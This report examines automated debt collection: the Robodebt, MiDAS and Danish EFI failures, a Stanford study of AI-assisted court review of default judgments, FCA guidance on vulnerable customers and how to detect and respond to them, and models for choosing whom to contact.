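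#### Why nobody stopped it

The department responsible for welfare policy had legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. Its March 2015 proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way the department assessed income wouldn't change. Tribunals then repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the scheme carried on for everyone else. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The government ended it only after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging process broke the law.

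The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of around A$4,070 each, according to Beach (2026), the judge who approved the second compensation settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them by deducting money from their benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts.

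The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the Royal Commission found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". The deaths may have led to internal reviews of the individual cases, but Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that they didn't lead either department to examine the scheme as a whole. A collector that learns of a death possibly linked to a disputed debt should check every other debt that the same rule produced.

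Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The prime minister, Albanese, quoted this passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when the report came out in July 2023. Holmes found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Her 57 recommendations include a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

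Holmes also referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the Commission first declined to investigate, then agreed to after its inspector found that the commissioner's conflict of interest had undermined that decision. The Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly. The Commission sent neither case to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation aren't admissible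 in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

#### The second settlement

A first class action settlement in 2021 paid A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, which let them argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared. The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

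About 125,000 people registered, according to the broadcaster SBS, so the fund averages A$3,800 each before deducting A$35 million for the company that financed the litigation. People who repaid money they didn't owe can take A$1,750 without giving evidence of harm. Those who repaid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount taken, can take A$1,000 if they show the demand caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can ask for an individual assessment instead, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Relatives who became mentally ill after a death to which Robodebt contributed can also claim. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

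The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. That figure includes the full A$1.76 billion of cancelled and refunded debts, of which people had paid only A$751 million. The government had demanded the other A$1 billion or so but never received it, so people will have received about A$1.34 billion. The welfare package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

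In November 2026 Australia's Treasurer confirmed a pause in tax office letters prompting employers to deal with unpaid pension contributions, after reports likened the letters to Robodebt, according to *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations* (Tse, 2026).

### Michigan and Denmark

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake, with harsher penalties. Its system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), started in October 2013 and for almost two years could decide without human involvement that someone had claimed benefits fraudulently. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly across the weeks of that quarter. A person who worked in January and claimed in March could therefore appear to have worked while claiming.

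MiDAS sent these people a questionnaire, often through an online account that they no longer checked. If they didn't reply within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud. They then had to repay the benefit with interest, plus a penalty of four times the benefit. Someone with $2,000 of disputed benefit would be billed $10,000 before interest.

The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that about 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made with no human involvement were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The second group may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped. But an error rate of 44% shows that putting a person somewhere in the process isn't enough, especially if they see only what the software has concluded. The state refunded about $21 million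 and later agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in 2024.

In September 2013 the Danish tax authority launched EFI (*Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem*, "one common collection system") to collect money owed to public bodies, including unpaid taxes and fines. These debts had different rules on interest, time limits and the order in which payments should clear them, and the creditors' data was often too poor for software to apply the rules correctly. Government lawyers found that EFI was collecting some debts unlawfully, including debts too old to enforce, and ministers shut it down in September 2015.

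Many of the people EFI pursued had owed the money at some point, whereas Robodebt and MiDAS often created debts that had never existed. The Danish authority could no longer tell which of its claims were still valid. It had also cut its collection staff because it expected the software to do the work. Collection slowed sharply while people and businesses owed public bodies more than 70 billion kroner, so the failure also hurt taxpayers and those who had paid on time.

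### When the check is left to a court

Private collectors in the United States usually need a court judgment before they can take someone's wages, which ought to protect people from false debts. But a court normally learns that a claim is wrong when the defendant contests it, and in Los Angeles defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Like the department in Australia, the court system proceeds when someone doesn't respond, although that person may never have received the papers or may not have recognised the company suing them.

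Debt lawsuits are increasing. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* reports that filings in 2025 reached 198% of their 2019 level in St. Louis County, Missouri, and 168% in Suffolk County, Massachusetts. Alabama had more filings than in any previous year on record. In the four states with data, one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many cases as in 2019 and accounted for 23% of all debt suits. Fewer than 4% of the people sued have a lawyer. In Michigan, one woman lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she hadn't known about.

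Some states have responded by making collectors file more documents. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that require collectors to file papers such as a recent statement, the original contract or a record of each sale of the debt, and require courts to check them. These laws give debt buyers a reason to obtain the paperwork before suing, but they work only if somebody reads it. According to Pew, research in California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggests that courts with similar rules may not be examining the documents thoroughly.

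### The Los Angeles study

The most detailed evidence comes from a project between Stanford University and the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. Court staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year, spending about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had already ruled for a debt buyer. Three law students independently checked each case against guidelines the team had written with judges and court attorneys, and the majority view counted as the right answer.

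In 4% of the cases the students found a defect that should have blocked the judgment, such as a claim filed too late or a missing record of who had owned the debt. In another 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected first. At 4%, about 1,200 of 30,000 judgments a year would be wrong. The estimate is rough because it is based on only seven or eight of 188 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%.

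The audit checked whether the paperwork complied with California law, and did not investigate whether the defendants owed the money. Some people with defective files probably owed it. Others may have owed nothing even though the buyer's documents were in order, and reviewing those documents would not show that.

The team then built an AI tool, the Default Assistant, to help court staff with seven checks:

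- The amount in the request for judgment is no higher than the amount in the original claim.
- The file contains a contract, or a statement showing a purchase, payment or balance transfer, as evidence that the person agreed to the debt.
- Somebody with personal knowledge of the business records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
- Evidence supports the balance on the date when the original lender charged off the debt.
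- Evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the buyer sued within four years of it.
- Evidence supports the debtor's name and last known address.
- Evidence supports every sale of the debt since charge-off.

A case file averages about 55 pages, many of them scanned images. The tool converts the pages into text, then retrieves the few that seem relevant to each check. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables from those pages. Ordinary software then looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any it can't find, which prevents the model from relying on evidence it has made up. The model uses the remaining evidence to recommend whether the case passes the check, and cites its sources. The human reviewer can click through to the cited page and decide.

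The team tested the tool by randomly assigning 66 law students to review cases with or without it. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average check and 25.9% faster.

#### Reconciling the results with Pew's figures

Pew reports much larger effects for the same project, with 53% fewer errors and 33% less time. Both numbers match an earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, which used the same 66 students but a slightly larger set of cases. The 53% is the largest reduction in errors on any single check, and the 33% is the largest reduction in time, on a different check.

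| Result with the tool | Earlier version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy, average check | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Time saved, average check | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Fewer errors, best single check (charge-off balance) | 53% | 62% |
| Less time, best single check (last payment date) | 33% | 34% |

The size of the effect also depends on whether one counts right or wrong answers. In the July version, students without the tool got about 88% of the checks right, and those with it got nearly 94%. That is a gain in accuracy of about 6%, but roughly 45% fewer errors, because the share of wrong answers fell from about 12% to a little over 6%. Pew's 53% therefore overstates the average by less than it first appears to. The 33% is a clearer exaggeration, since the average saving was about a quarter.

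#### What the tool would change in a real court

The benefits were uneven. Students with the tool caught 94% of inflated amounts, compared with 61% for students without it. They also caught 82% of defects serious enough to block a judgment, compared with 73%, but there were only 11 such defects, so the difference is a single case. Neither group caught more than half of the gaps in the record of who had owned the debt. Students accepted some of the tool's mistakes but caught most of them.

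False alarms, which harm creditors with valid claims, also fell. When students rejected a case over the date of the last payment, they were right 41% of the time without the tool and 57% of the time with it. A real court would still need to check again before rejecting a claim on that ground.

The time saving may not carry over to court staff either. The students' average times work out to a little under six minutes a case without the tool and a little over four with it, and court staff already take about four. The tool might let staff review cases more carefully in the same time, but it probably wouldn't let them review many more.

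Some of the improvement might not need AI. In one part of the audit sample, the court had rejected none of the 92 requests on the grounds the study covered, although six had defects that should have blocked judgment. The unaided students were stricter than the court, but they had more time and a website that took them through every requirement, which the court's normal procedure doesn't do. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist itself may have raised accuracy. A court with no budget for AI could start by adopting a similar checklist.

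To test for bias, the team also swapped defendants' names for ones suggesting a different race or gender, and found almost no difference in the tool's accuracy. It plans a year-long study in the court, which should show whether reviewers come to rely on the tool too much once it is routine. Reviewers will need to keep up, because debt buyers can use AI to file more lawsuits. According to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts*, the Stanford team is also working on a tool for the people being sued. That tool could matter more, since defendants can tell the court things that the debt buyer's file leaves out.

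### Checks to run before contacting anyone

A debt reaches court only after months of letters and calls. Robodebt did much of its damage before any hearing, because many people believed the first letter. The collector should therefore check that the debt is owed before contacting anyone. Most of these checks need only a rules engine and decent records, and a language model can help with those that involve reading documents.

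- The person is the right one. The system matches the full name, date of birth and a past address. If only the name matches, it leaves the account alone until a human has resolved the doubt.
- The collector owns the debt or has authority to collect it, with a record of each sale since the original creditor.
- The balance adds up. Starting from a dated statement, the system adds interest and charges, subtracts payments and arrives at the amount it is about to demand. It asks the previous owner about payments made around the date of each sale.
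- Every figure comes from a record covering the right period. If the system has had to estimate, the collector gets the actual record from whoever holds it, such as an employer or bank, before claiming that a debt exists.
- The debt is still enforceable. The system checks the time limit, and looks for any bankruptcy, debt relief order or Breathing Space. The Royal Commission wanted Australia to restore a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, so that recipients would be treated like other debtors.
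- No dispute is open. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian agency stop recovery while someone is challenging a debt, unless the law expressly allows it to continue. If the debt has been sold or passed to an agency, the hold has to go with it.

The collector should also test these checks on a random sample before launch, with staff comparing each result against the original documents. If Australian officials had compared even 20 averaged incomes with the payslips behind them, they would almost certainly have seen that the method didn't work. Finding rarer errors takes a larger sample. If staff check 300 accounts and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In a scheme the size of Robodebt, 1% would still be more than 4,000 people, so the first message should explain where the figure came from and give a phone number that reaches someone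 who can correct it.

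## Recognising people in vulnerable circumstances

A collector can harm someone in debt even when the balance is correct. The FCA describes a client of a debt management firm who wrote to say that they had cancer, had stopped work for treatment and were living on benefits. They enclosed new income and spending figures and asked for help. An employee received the letter and did nothing, so for six months the firm went on taking payments the client couldn't afford.

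This client had explained everything in the letter, and the firm only had to act on it. Other people in vulnerable circumstances give less obvious signs, or none, and some firms now use software to try to identify these people. The software is useful only if the firm then helps the people it finds.

### Debt, mental illness and suicide

The most familiar British figures on debt and mental health come from a charity, the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute. They also appear in the Government Debt Management Function's *Debt Management Communications Toolkit* (2025), a guide for public bodies that recover debts. Among people in problem debt, 46% also have a mental health problem. People in problem debt are three times as likely as others to have thought about suicide in the past year, and more than 100,000 people in England attempt suicide each year while in problem debt. The charity published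 this research in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic and the rise in living costs that followed.

*The relationship between personal unsecured debt and mental and physical health* (Richardson, Elliott and Roberts, 2013) pooled the results of earlier studies and found that the odds of having a mental disorder were about three times as high for people in debt. Most of those studies surveyed people only once, so they couldn't show whether the debt or the disorder came first.

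Illness and debt can plausibly each cause the other. Illness can cut someone's income and make it hard to open letters or compare options, while debt brings worry, and demands for payment add to it. The toolkit includes the story of Martin, who received a letter from a government department in 2021 claiming that he owed more than £3,000. Over 22 months, he and the person who helps manage his benefits spent more than ten hours on the phone and received about 14 letters, many of them contradictory. His mental health suffered, and he felt like drinking again after years of sobriety. The department then admitted that he had never owed the money, so the harm came from the demands rather than from debt.

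Illness also affects whether a collector hears from someone at all. According to research cited by the Government Debt Management Function, 75% of people who have had mental health problems have serious difficulty with at least one common way of communicating. Someone who never answers the phone might reply to an email.

### What the FCA expects of firms

The main British guidance is the FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), usually known as FG21/1. The FCA defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. The risk therefore depends partly on the firm's behaviour, and a recently widowed customer may come to no harm if the bank handles the account well.

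The FCA groups these circumstances under four drivers:

- Health includes physical disability, severe or long-term illness, mental health conditions and addiction.
- Life events include bereavement, job loss, the end of a relationship, domestic abuse and caring for someone.
- Resilience is the ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock. Low savings, erratic income and over-indebtedness all reduce it.
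- Capability covers confidence with money, literacy, numeracy, English and digital skills.

The FCA lists over-indebtedness as a characteristic of vulnerability, so most of the people a debt collector contacts have at least one such characteristic. A yes-or-no flag for vulnerability would therefore give the collector very little information. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk, and wants firms to work out what harm a person faces and what they need. It also suggests that firms avoid using the word "vulnerable" with customers, since many people dislike the label.

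Firms should understand their customers' needs, train their staff, and design services and messages to suit those needs. They should monitor whether vulnerable customers get results as good as everyone else's. Frontline staff should notice clear signs of vulnerability and follow them up with a sensitive question. These signs include payments that stop suddenly, a mention of medication, repeated requests to hear something again, and remarks such as "I can't read my bill" or "I hate these press buttons". The FCA doesn't expect staff to look for vulnerability when there are no signs of it. Firms that use automated systems to deal with people in financial difficulty should make sure that a human can step in when a vulnerable customer needs help.

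Firms don't have to take every step the FCA suggests, but they must meet the standard of treating customers fairly and, since 2023, the Consumer Duty. In 2024 the FCA checked their progress by surveying 725 firms and 1,500 consumers and looking at smaller groups of firms in detail. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) reports that most of the 29 firms asked about monitoring couldn't show that they tracked results for vulnerable customers and acted on what they found. They often measured processes such as call times instead. Some call handlers at banks and building societies didn't check what their firm had already recorded about a customer's needs.

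The FCA nevertheless left the guidance unchanged because the charities, trade bodies and academics it consulted still found it useful, according to its *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*. A further review in July 2026 found "encouraging steps", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review* (2026), though firms still had to consider how to meet these customers' needs.

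### Nearly half of adults, but few customers on record

In May 2024, 26.4 million UK adults (49%) had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025). Many firms identify a much smaller share of their clients as vulnerable. In the speech *Vulnerability is not a buzzword* (2024), FCA director Reynolds said that portfolio managers had identified 5% of their clients as vulnerable in a 2023 survey, and stockbrokers less than 1%. A quarter of the portfolio managers and half of the stockbroking firms reported no vulnerable clients.

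These are wealth firms, and their clients are usually better off than people in arrears. But nearly a third of adults with £50,000 or more to invest had a characteristic of vulnerability in 2022. If the portfolio managers' clients resemble that group, the firms had recognised roughly one in six of their vulnerable clients. The position has since improved. According to the FCA's *Wealth management survey report 2026* (2026), 83% of portfolio management firms had identified at least one vulnerable client in 2024/25, up from 68% in the first survey, though one client is a low bar. Baxter's *Most advisers consider fewer than 10% of their clients as vulnerable* reports a separate survey by the investment company Schroders, in which 68% of 272 financial advisers put fewer than a tenth of their clients in this category.

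Some of the gap is harmless. Many people with one of these characteristics need nothing different from their firm, and Reynolds stressed that the FCA sets no target. One firm told the FCA that it had no vulnerable clients, but officials who visited found that it had been adapting documents for several people with accessibility needs without recording why.

Debt collectors should expect many of their customers to be vulnerable. StepChange's head of policy, quoted in *Regulator urges vulnerable customers to open up to financial firms*, says 55% of people with debts also have another vulnerability. People who seek advice may differ from those who don't, but a collector that has recorded needs for only 5% of its customers is probably missing many others.

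### Government debts, and the rules in other countries

The FCA doesn't supervise government departments that collect their own debts. The Government Debt Management Function wrote its toolkit for them, with help from debt charities and the collection industry. The toolkit advises public bodies to put offers of support ahead of warnings, to mention free debt advice from the first message, and to name no more than two advice agencies, because too much choice can put people off. People should be able to switch from phone to email without starting again. Bodies that introduce AI should begin with a small project, keep a log of every conversation and remember that a poorly trained chatbot can give false information.

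Australian credit law has stricter rules on responding to requests for help. A borrower who tells the lender, in speech or in writing, that they can't meet their repayments has given a hardship notice. The lender then generally has 21 days to decide or to ask for more information. It doesn't have to agree to a change, but if it refuses it must give reasons and tell the borrower about the independent complaints body. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered National Australia Bank and a subsidiary to pay A$15.5 million for failing to answer 345 hardship applications in time. A lender there that uses a chatbot has to recognise a hardship notice in ordinary conversation, because the deadline applies even if the software fails to detect the notice.

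The United States has no general equivalent of FG21/1. The nearest thing is the ban on abusive practices, which prohibits exploitation but doesn't oblige a collector to notice that someone is ill. Federal rules place a more active duty on most mortgage companies, which must try to speak to a borrower by the 36th day after a missed payment and, where appropriate, explain the help available.

The European Union goes further than either country on detection. Its 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to have procedures for detecting customers in financial difficulty early and to refer them to debt advice. It covers most consumer credit but not mortgages. The directive concerns financial difficulty, so a lender could comply and still miss a customer's illness or abusive partner.

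### How systems look for signs

The FCA lists the use of AI to identify possible vulnerability among its examples of good practice, but it gives no accuracy figures, so the listing isn't evidence that any particular product works. Each method of identifying vulnerability misses different people, so a collector needs to know what each one can pick up.

#### Asking people

The simplest method is to ask, through a text box in an app, a question during a call or a few options in a chat window. People usually know more about their situation than any model could infer. However, only four in ten people with characteristics of vulnerability have told any of their financial firms about their circumstances, and only 19% felt that their provider had encouraged them to. In *Regulator urges vulnerable customers to open up to financial firms*, 25% said they felt uncomfortable explaining their situation,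 and 37% mentioned embarrassment. But among those who did speak up, 74% agreed that the firm asked the right questions and 58% said it made changes as a result.

The wording of the question probably matters. "Are you vulnerable?" encourages people to say no, while "Would it be easier to deal with this in writing?" is about something the firm can provide. Even a good question will miss people who don't know they have a problem. In trials of five everyday documents by the organisation Plain Numbers, no more than 35% of readers of each document answered at least four of five questions about it correctly, yet at least 60% believed they had understood it. Asking can also be dangerous for someone whose abusive partner reads their messages, so a firm shouldn't repeat the answer in a letter or a shared account.

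Websites can offer help without asking visitors about their circumstances. Some show a link to a human adviser when a visitor hesitates for a long time or enters inconsistent information. Nobody has to label the visitor as vulnerable, and a mistaken offer does almost no harm.

#### Words in calls and messages

A keyword system searches messages or call transcripts for listed words such as "suicide", "cancer" or "carer". It ignores context, so it may flag a customer who jokes that the hold music is killing him and miss one who writes "none of this will matter after Friday". A large language model uses the surrounding words, so it should handle both cases better. It can also recognise a problem described in words that aren't on the list.

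Phone calls add another source of error because software usually has to transcribe speech before analysing the words. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from five large technology companies and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Transcription has improved since then, but collectors still need to test it on their own callers, including people with strong accents or speech impairments.

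A system that analyses text can only use what a person says. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies in which clinicians or researchers had asked people about suicidal thoughts. Only about 41% of those who later died by suicide had reported any. People are unlikely to be more open with a debt collector, so a conversation without warning signs doesn't show that someone is safe.

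#### Tone of voice

Voice analysis software cuts a recording into short slices and measures pitch, loudness, speed and pauses, but does not analyse the words. A model then scores the voice, based on training recordings that people have labelled, for example as "calm" or "stressed". The labels are often guesses, and in many datasets actors performed the emotions. Models that do well on such recordings usually do worse on real speech from another source.

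Even a correct measurement may be weak evidence of the cause. Fast breathing could come from panic, asthma or a flight of stairs, and a severely depressed person may sound flat and calm. A call handler who hears someone out of breath can ask if they are all right, but a system that stores a stress score without asking can't correct its mistake in the same way. Voice analysis also carries the most legal risk of these methods.

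#### Payments and spending

A bank can look for missed payments, regular overdraft charges or a salary that stops arriving. A predictive model can combine these signs and alert staff before the customer falls far behind. Its main advantage over the other methods is that it can help people who would never call.

The data show that something has changed but rarely why. A salary may disappear because the customer lost their job or because they moved it to another bank. Someone who has been poor and ill for years may show no change at all, and someone who skips meals to pay on time looks like a reliable customer. A debt buyer sees only payments on its own account, so it has far less information than a bank.

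#### Incoming letters

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses AI to sort some of the letters ("white mail") that benefit claimants send it. It receives as many as 25,000 letters and messages a day, according to a January 2025 Guardian report on internal documents. Software converts them into text and flags people who may be vulnerable, so that staff can deal with them sooner. According to the documents, claimants didn't need to know about the system.

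A similar tool could have put the letter from the client with cancer in front of someone on the day it arrived. But if staff answer flagged letters first, everyone else waits longer, including people in crisis whom the software has missed. The software could be more likely to miss letters that are short, poorly handwritten or in the writer's second language. An office that sorts letters this way should set a maximum wait for unflagged letters and have staff read a random sample of them every day.

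### What a detector does to 10,000 contacts

In an invented example, a debt collector has 10,000 calls and messages in a month, and the person is in crisis in 200 of them. A detector that catches 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest finds 160 and misses 40. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800, so staff have 650 cases to review. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take about 160 hours, or roughly one full-time employee for the month.

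Only about a quarter of the people the detector flags are in crisis, even though it correctly clears about 95% of those who aren't. People in crisis make up 2% of contacts, so wrongly flagging about 5% of everyone else produces more false flags than correct ones. If 20 of 10,000 contacts were from people in crisis, the same detector would flag 515 contacts, 16 of them correctly.

The collector can save staff time by making the detector stricter. A stricter setting might, for example, catch 60% of people in crisis and wrongly flag only 1% of the rest.

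| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis found | 160 | 120 |
| People in crisis missed | 40 | 80 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 490 | 98 |
| Total cases to review | 650 | 218 |
| Review time | 162.5 hours | 54.5 hours |

The stricter setting saves 108 hours of staff time but misses 40 more people, so the original setting takes 2.7 hours for each extra person it finds. At £20 an hour, that costs £54 per person. A collector that chooses the stricter setting because "most alerts are false" should have to justify not spending £54 to find each of those people.

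The collector can't see the 40 misses directly, because they are scattered among 9,350 unflagged contacts, at a rate of about one in 234. Staff would have to review around 2,300 of these contacts to find ten misses, which at 15 minutes each would take longer than reviewing all the flags. It takes less staff time to estimate the miss rate by sending the system test messages from people who have been through a debt crisis and reviewing a smaller random sample of real contacts. The collector can also check whether people who later disclosed a serious problem had shown signs of it in earlier messages.

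### What should happen after a flag

The first step is to pause collection, which software can do immediately. The pause has to cover automatic reminders, attempts to take card payments, legal action and any planned sale of the debt, and it should last until a person has reviewed the case. The collector loses little if hundreds of people who aren't in crisis miss a reminder for a few days. UK consumer credit rules already require a firm to suspend recovery when someone tells it that a customer might lack the mental capacity to manage the debt.

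The system then hands the customer over to a member of staff with the authority to freeze interest, accept a lower payment or change how the firm contacts them. The FCA recommends a "warm handover", in which the first person introduces the customer to the specialist. An automated system can do something similar by passing on a short summary and telling the customer who will speak to them and when. If nobody is available, it should book a time and keep the pause in place. In one good example from FG21/1, the lender of a customer on long-term sick leave froze interest for several months, accepted a lower payment and moved the account to a specialist team so that the debt wouldn't be sold.

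Customers should have to explain their circumstances only once. Staff can use a routine called TEXAS, which grew out of a study of mental health and debt collection. They thank the person, explain how the firm will use the information, obtain explicit consent or check for objections, ask about the effect on the person's needs, and signpost sources of help. The record should give the need, the date, when to review it, and whether it was stated by the customer or inferred by software. The record should appear on the screen before the next call begins, since the FCA found that some call handlers never looked at the notes.

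When someone talks about suicide, the system should give a fixed response approved by people with clinical expertise. A language model can help recognise such talk, but it shouldn't write the reply, because its wording could vary between conversations and nobody could check it in advance. The system should stop mentioning the debt, acknowledge what the person has said, and connect them to a trained member of staff straight away. Meanwhile, it should give them the number of a crisis line (116 123 for Samaritans in the UK, 988 in the United States, or 13 11 14 for Lifeline in Australia) and the emergency number for immediate danger. It shouldn't end the conversation itself.

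The member of staff can then ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed earlier studies and found no sign that asking increases suicidal thoughts. The FCA accepts that firms may need to inform the authorities when someone's life is at serious risk. Afterwards, the pause should stay in place until a specialist has agreed the next step with the customer, so that the customer doesn't receive a routine demand the following morning.

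### Health data and emotion recognition

Detecting vulnerability raises a privacy objection, because a collector that records who is depressed holds information many people wouldn't tell their family. UK and EU data protection law treats health information as special category data, so a firm needs a general legal basis to use it and must also meet an extra condition. An entry such as "send letters in large print" may also count as health information if someone could infer a health problem from it.

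UK law allows a firm to record a person's health information with their explicit consent. It also allows a firm to do so without consent to protect the economic wellbeing of an adult at risk, if asking for consent would be unreasonable or would undermine the protection. In that case, the firm must show that recording the information is necessary and have a written policy. *CII calls out “hesitant” vulnerable customer data processing* (Simms, 2026) reports that the Chartered Insurance Institute has published guidance to help firms handle this kind of data. A firm can usually limit the intrusion by recording what the person needs and leaving out the diagnosis. It should also delete the record when the need has passed.

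These conditions are much easier to meet for information a customer volunteers than for information software infers from their voice. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then worth more than €600,000, after the bank used AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded calls and decide whom to call back. The bank had neither told customers properly nor shown that its interests outweighed theirs.

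The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the voice. It bans this in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A collector may therefore analyse a customer's voice for emotion, but generally not its own call handler's. The Act classes permitted emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. It also requires firms to inform the people affected. Systems that analyse only written words fall outside the definition, although data protection law still applies.

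The UK has no equivalent statute. The Information Commissioner's Office, its data protection regulator, warned in 2022 that emotion analysis technology was immature and could discriminate, and said it had yet to see any that met data protection requirements. A collector's AI supplier may also forbid emotion analysis, as Anthropic generally does. Given the weak evidence and the legal risk, collectors would do better to avoid voice analysis and spend the money on staff to answer the phone.

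#### Using a flag against the customer

A flag could also harm the person it was supposed to help if a lender refused them credit, or a collector pressed harder on someone it knew to be easily frightened. This fear has some basis, since Reynolds described a wealth firm whose written policy was to turn away clients with certain health, age and financial vulnerabilities, and the FCA had to step in. The firm wasn't following the policy, and some of the clients it excluded were paying fees of up to 65% of their portfolio in a single year.

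The AI Act bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Firms can make it harder to use a vulnerability flag this way by storing it separately from the data that feeds credit scores and collection rankings, and by logging every time someone opens it. They should also check whether flagged customers get fewer repayment plans or more refusals than unflagged customers with similar finances, which would mean the flag is hurting them.

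#### False claims written with AI

Most of the steps a vulnerability flag should trigger cost the lender little. If a lender pays 10% a year to borrow money, pausing collection of a £500 debt for 30 days costs it about £4, so it can afford to pause collection on many false claims to avoid pursuing one person in crisis. False claims are a real problem for a system that grants large concessions on the basis of a good letter, because anyone can now ask a chatbot for a moving letter about an illness they don't have.

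Writing off a debt costs more, so the lender can reasonably ask for evidence, such as a benefit award or a short note from a support worker. The evidence should be about the person's circumstances, not the style of the letter. Software that tries to detect AI-written text would be a poor test of honesty, because people with low literacy, limited English or a mental illness have good reasons to get help with writing. In England, 18% of adults aged 16 to 65 have low literacy, and some of them will be using a chatbot to describe a genuine problem clearly for the first time.

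## Contacting people who owe money

After checking debts and pausing collection for people in crisis, a collector has to decide which of the remaining people to contact, when, and through which channel, such as a call, text, email or letter. Collectors now use models to make many of these choices and AI voices to make some of the calls.

### How a model chooses whom to call

Most debt collection calls go unanswered. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that human staff at a large Chinese online lender got an answer to only about 16% of their calls on the first day of calling. A collector with limited staff therefore gains a lot from calling the right people.

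PAYMENT, an early model described in an American Economic Association article, used records of millions of past contacts to choose between a taped message, a live call and no action. It chose no action for a low-risk customer who had missed two payments, and a live call for a customer with a mixed credit history who owed at least $750 and hadn't paid for three months.

In *Data-driven Consumer Debt Collection via Machine Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming*, Wang estimates the value of calling each person once more. The method predicts how likely each person is to settle, given the current state of their case, and how much a call would change that. Each day the collector makes as many calls as it can, starting with the people for whom a call adds the most value. In simplified form, the value of a call is the debt multiplied by how much the call raises the chance of payment.

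The invented figures below are for four people who each owe £400.

| Borrower | Chance of paying without a call | Chance of paying after a call | Expected payment after a call | Extra payment the call brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for payday | 90% | 91% | £364 | £4 |
| Forgot the due date | 70% | 85% | £340 | £60 |
| Frightened of collectors | 30% | 65% | £260 | £140 |
| Has no money | 2% | 4% | £16 | £8 |

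A model that ranks people by expected payment puts someone waiting for payday at the top, but calling them achieves little because they would probably pay anyway. Wang's approach avoids this mistake. In a field experiment, it collected more debt in less time and with far fewer calls than the business's long-standing schedule.

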